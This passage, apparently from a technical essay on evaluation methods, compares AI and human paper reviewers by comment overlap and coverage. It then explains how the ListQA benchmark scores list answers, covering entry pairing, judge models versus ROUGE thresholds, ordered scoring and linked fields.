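Moussa and colleagues used only papers whose reviewers broadly agreed, but on most papers, reviewers who reach the same overall opinion give different reasons for it. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of papers from Nature-family journals with 45 expert scientists, found that only 25.8% of one human reviewer's comments made the same criticism as a comment in another's review. For 43.8%, the other reviewer had at least commented on the same part of the work.

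In the same study, only 3.4% of pairs of comments, one from each reviewer, made the same criticism of the same target. This figure is much lower than 25.8% mainly because it has a larger denominator. If two reviews have eight comments each and share two, they share a quarter of their comments but only 2 of 64 pairs, or 3.1%.

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found similar results in an earlier and larger study, *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?* The average overlap between two human reviewers was 28.6% for Nature-family journals and 35.3% for ICLR. The overlap between GPT-4 and one human reviewer was slightly higher, at 30.9% and 39.2%. A model that covers only a third of a reviewer's comments may therefore do as well as a second human reviewer. Overlap also depends on the paper. Two human reviewers overlapped by 23.5% on the ICLR papers chosen for talks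 and by 43.8% on rejected ones, probably because weak papers have more obvious faults.

PRAIB's average precision of 0.71 is much higher than the 39.2% for GPT-4 on ICLR papers, although both measure the share of generated comments that match an individual reviewer's. Newer models and lenient matching may each explain part of the difference. Comparing two human reviews with the same matching method would show what score to expect from a person, but Żurawicki and colleagues don't report this. They also don't report a control like the one used by Liang and colleagues, who compared human reviews with GPT-4's comments on other papers. The overlap on ICLR fell to 3.9% in that control, so the original matches were mostly specific to the paper.

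Pooling several reviewers' comments gives a fairer standard. On the Nature-family papers, 57.6% of GPT-4's comments matched a point raised by at least one human reviewer, compared with 77.2% on ICLR papers. The number of reviewers who raise a point could also serve as its weight, as in the pyramid method for summaries. GPT-4 raised 11.4% of the points that only one reviewer of a Nature-family paper had made, but 31.7% of those that three or more had made. Severity is another possible weight. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026) examined 20 computer architecture papers and found that an automatic reviewer's recall was higher for comments that their human authors had rated as more severe.

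An AI comment that no human reviewer made may still be valid. In the Nature-family study, 57.6% of the AI comments without a human counterpart were rated highly significant, compared with 63.5% of those with one. As in code review, measuring precision against a few people's comments penalises a model for valid points that those people missed.

Low coverage can still reveal a fault if the same kind of comment is missing from many reviews. Liang and colleagues found that GPT-4 commented on novelty about one eleventh as often as people did. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) found a similar division with newer systems. The AI reviewers made more comments in total, especially on technical details and the validity of claims, but people remained the main source of higher-level judgements. Leaving novelty out of one review may reflect a difference of opinion, but leaving it out of hundreds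 is a weakness in the reviewer. Seeing this weakness requires a breakdown of coverage by type of comment, because a single average would hide it.

### Matching entries in a list

Factual lists avoid most of this disagreement, because a correct answer is the same for every grader. Each of the 9,045 questions in *ListQA* has a reference list of three to ten entries taken from Wikipedia tables. To score an answer, a program calculates the word overlap (ROUGE-1) between every answer entry and every reference entry, then pairs them one to one to maximize the total overlap. A judge model decides whether each pair agrees. Unpaired answer entries count as wrong, and the final score is the F-score of precision and recall.

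For the film award question, one model named three of the four winners and one film that had not won, so its precision, recall and F-score were all 0.75. One-to-one pairing also prevents an entry from earning credit more than once. It would lower precision for the spam filter reviews from 0.63 to 0.50, because comments A and B could not both match the complaint about a single data set.

Word overlap works well for the pairing step. People checked 3,313 pairs and found 99.7% of them correct. It is less reliable for deciding whether a paired entry is right:

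| Method | Agreement with people | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Judge model | 92.8% | 0.793 |
| ROUGE-1 of at least 0.5 | 89.3% | 0.735 |

The judge made about 240 errors on these entries and the ROUGE rule about 350. The gap is small compared with those in code review, because most list entries are names, dates or titles that have few paraphrases. Splitting the answer first also helps, since a good entry can no longer hide a bad one. But some errors are impossible to remove by changing the threshold, as these examples show:

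| Reference entry | Answer entry | ROUGE-1 | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New England Patriots | NE Patriots | 0.40 | yes |
| championship game | title game | 0.50 | yes |
| John Wick: Chapter 4 | John Wick: Chapter 3 | 0.75 | no |
| New England Patriots, 2000, 2019 | New England Patriots, 2002, 2019 | 0.80 | no |

Any threshold low enough to accept both correct answers also accepts both wrong ones. ROUGE treats all words equally, but two films or two dates may differ by only a single digit. A correct alias can score low because it may share few or no words with the full name.

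A small judge is enough for this task. Replacing the usual 120-billion-parameter judge with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model changed the F-scores of individual answers by only 0.022 on average.

The judge's F-scores agreed less closely with human ones on hierarchical lists, whose entries have additional fields such as a year or a result. The Pearson correlation was 0.974 for flat lists and 0.942 for hierarchical ones. One likely reason is that each entry gets one verdict for all its fields. A judge that wrongly rejects 3% of correct fields would reject about 9% of correct entries with three fields. Consistent with this, the judge's average scores were about 4% lower than the human ones on flat lists and 14% lower on hierarchical ones.

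The judge's instructions may add to the problem because their examples treat extra details inconsistently. One example accepts a name with a birthday that is not in the reference. Another rejects a correct football team and correct dates because the answer adds statistics that the judge can't check against the reference. A hierarchical answer is more likely to include extra fields of this kind.

Even factual references can be incomplete. An audit of 481 ListQA questions found errors in only 1.7%, but it compared each answer with its source Wikipedia table. If the table omits a valid entry, a model that supplies that entry loses points.

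### Order, nesting and linked fields

A plain checklist of entries ignores their order. For example, when asked for the first four winners of a game award, a model named all four but swapped the first two, and its answer still got an ordinary F-score of 1.0. For the 14.6% of questions that require a sequence, the benchmark also calculates an ordered score by comparing entries position by position, which gives this answer 0.5.

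Position-by-position scoring can be too harsh. An answer that left out the first of four winners and listed the other three in the right order would score zero, because every entry would be one place too early. The longest common subsequence from ROUGE-L, applied to whole entries instead of words, would give credit for all three.

A checklist that covers only whether a fact appears somewhere in the answer also misses errors in nesting. In one example, a model had to list undefeated college basketball teams with each team's year, record and result. It listed the teams, years and records but explained the results in a sentence below the list. ListQA marks the results as wrong because they are outside their entries. A content-only checklist would accept them, which would be reasonable for a human reader but not for a program that needs to read each entry separately.

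Review comments are also nested, since a criticism has a target within the paper and particular evidence may support it. The Nature-family study therefore checks separately whether targets, criticisms and evidence match. A single item such as "Discusses the control group" tests only the target, so both praise and criticism would pass.

The most serious loss is the link between fields. Another ListQA question asks which works by the singer Dua Lipa were nominated for a choreography award, and in which years. The reference pairs 2018 with "IDGAF", 2020 with "Physical", 2023 with "Dance the Night" and 2024 with "Houdini". If a checklist had one item for each year and one for each title, an answer that included all four years and all four titles would meet all eight items even if every pairing were wrong. ListQA's simplest recall measure, which searches for each field anywhere in the answer,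 would also give that answer a perfect score.

Items can preserve the link between each year and its title by including both, for example "States that the 2018 nomination was for 'IDGAF'". An answer that pairs the right years with the wrong titles would then score zero, as would one that gives the right years and no titles. To keep some partial credit, a grader could match entries by year and then score the fields within each match. Both answers would then score 0.5, with credit for the years but not the titles, and a separate item could penalise the false pairings.
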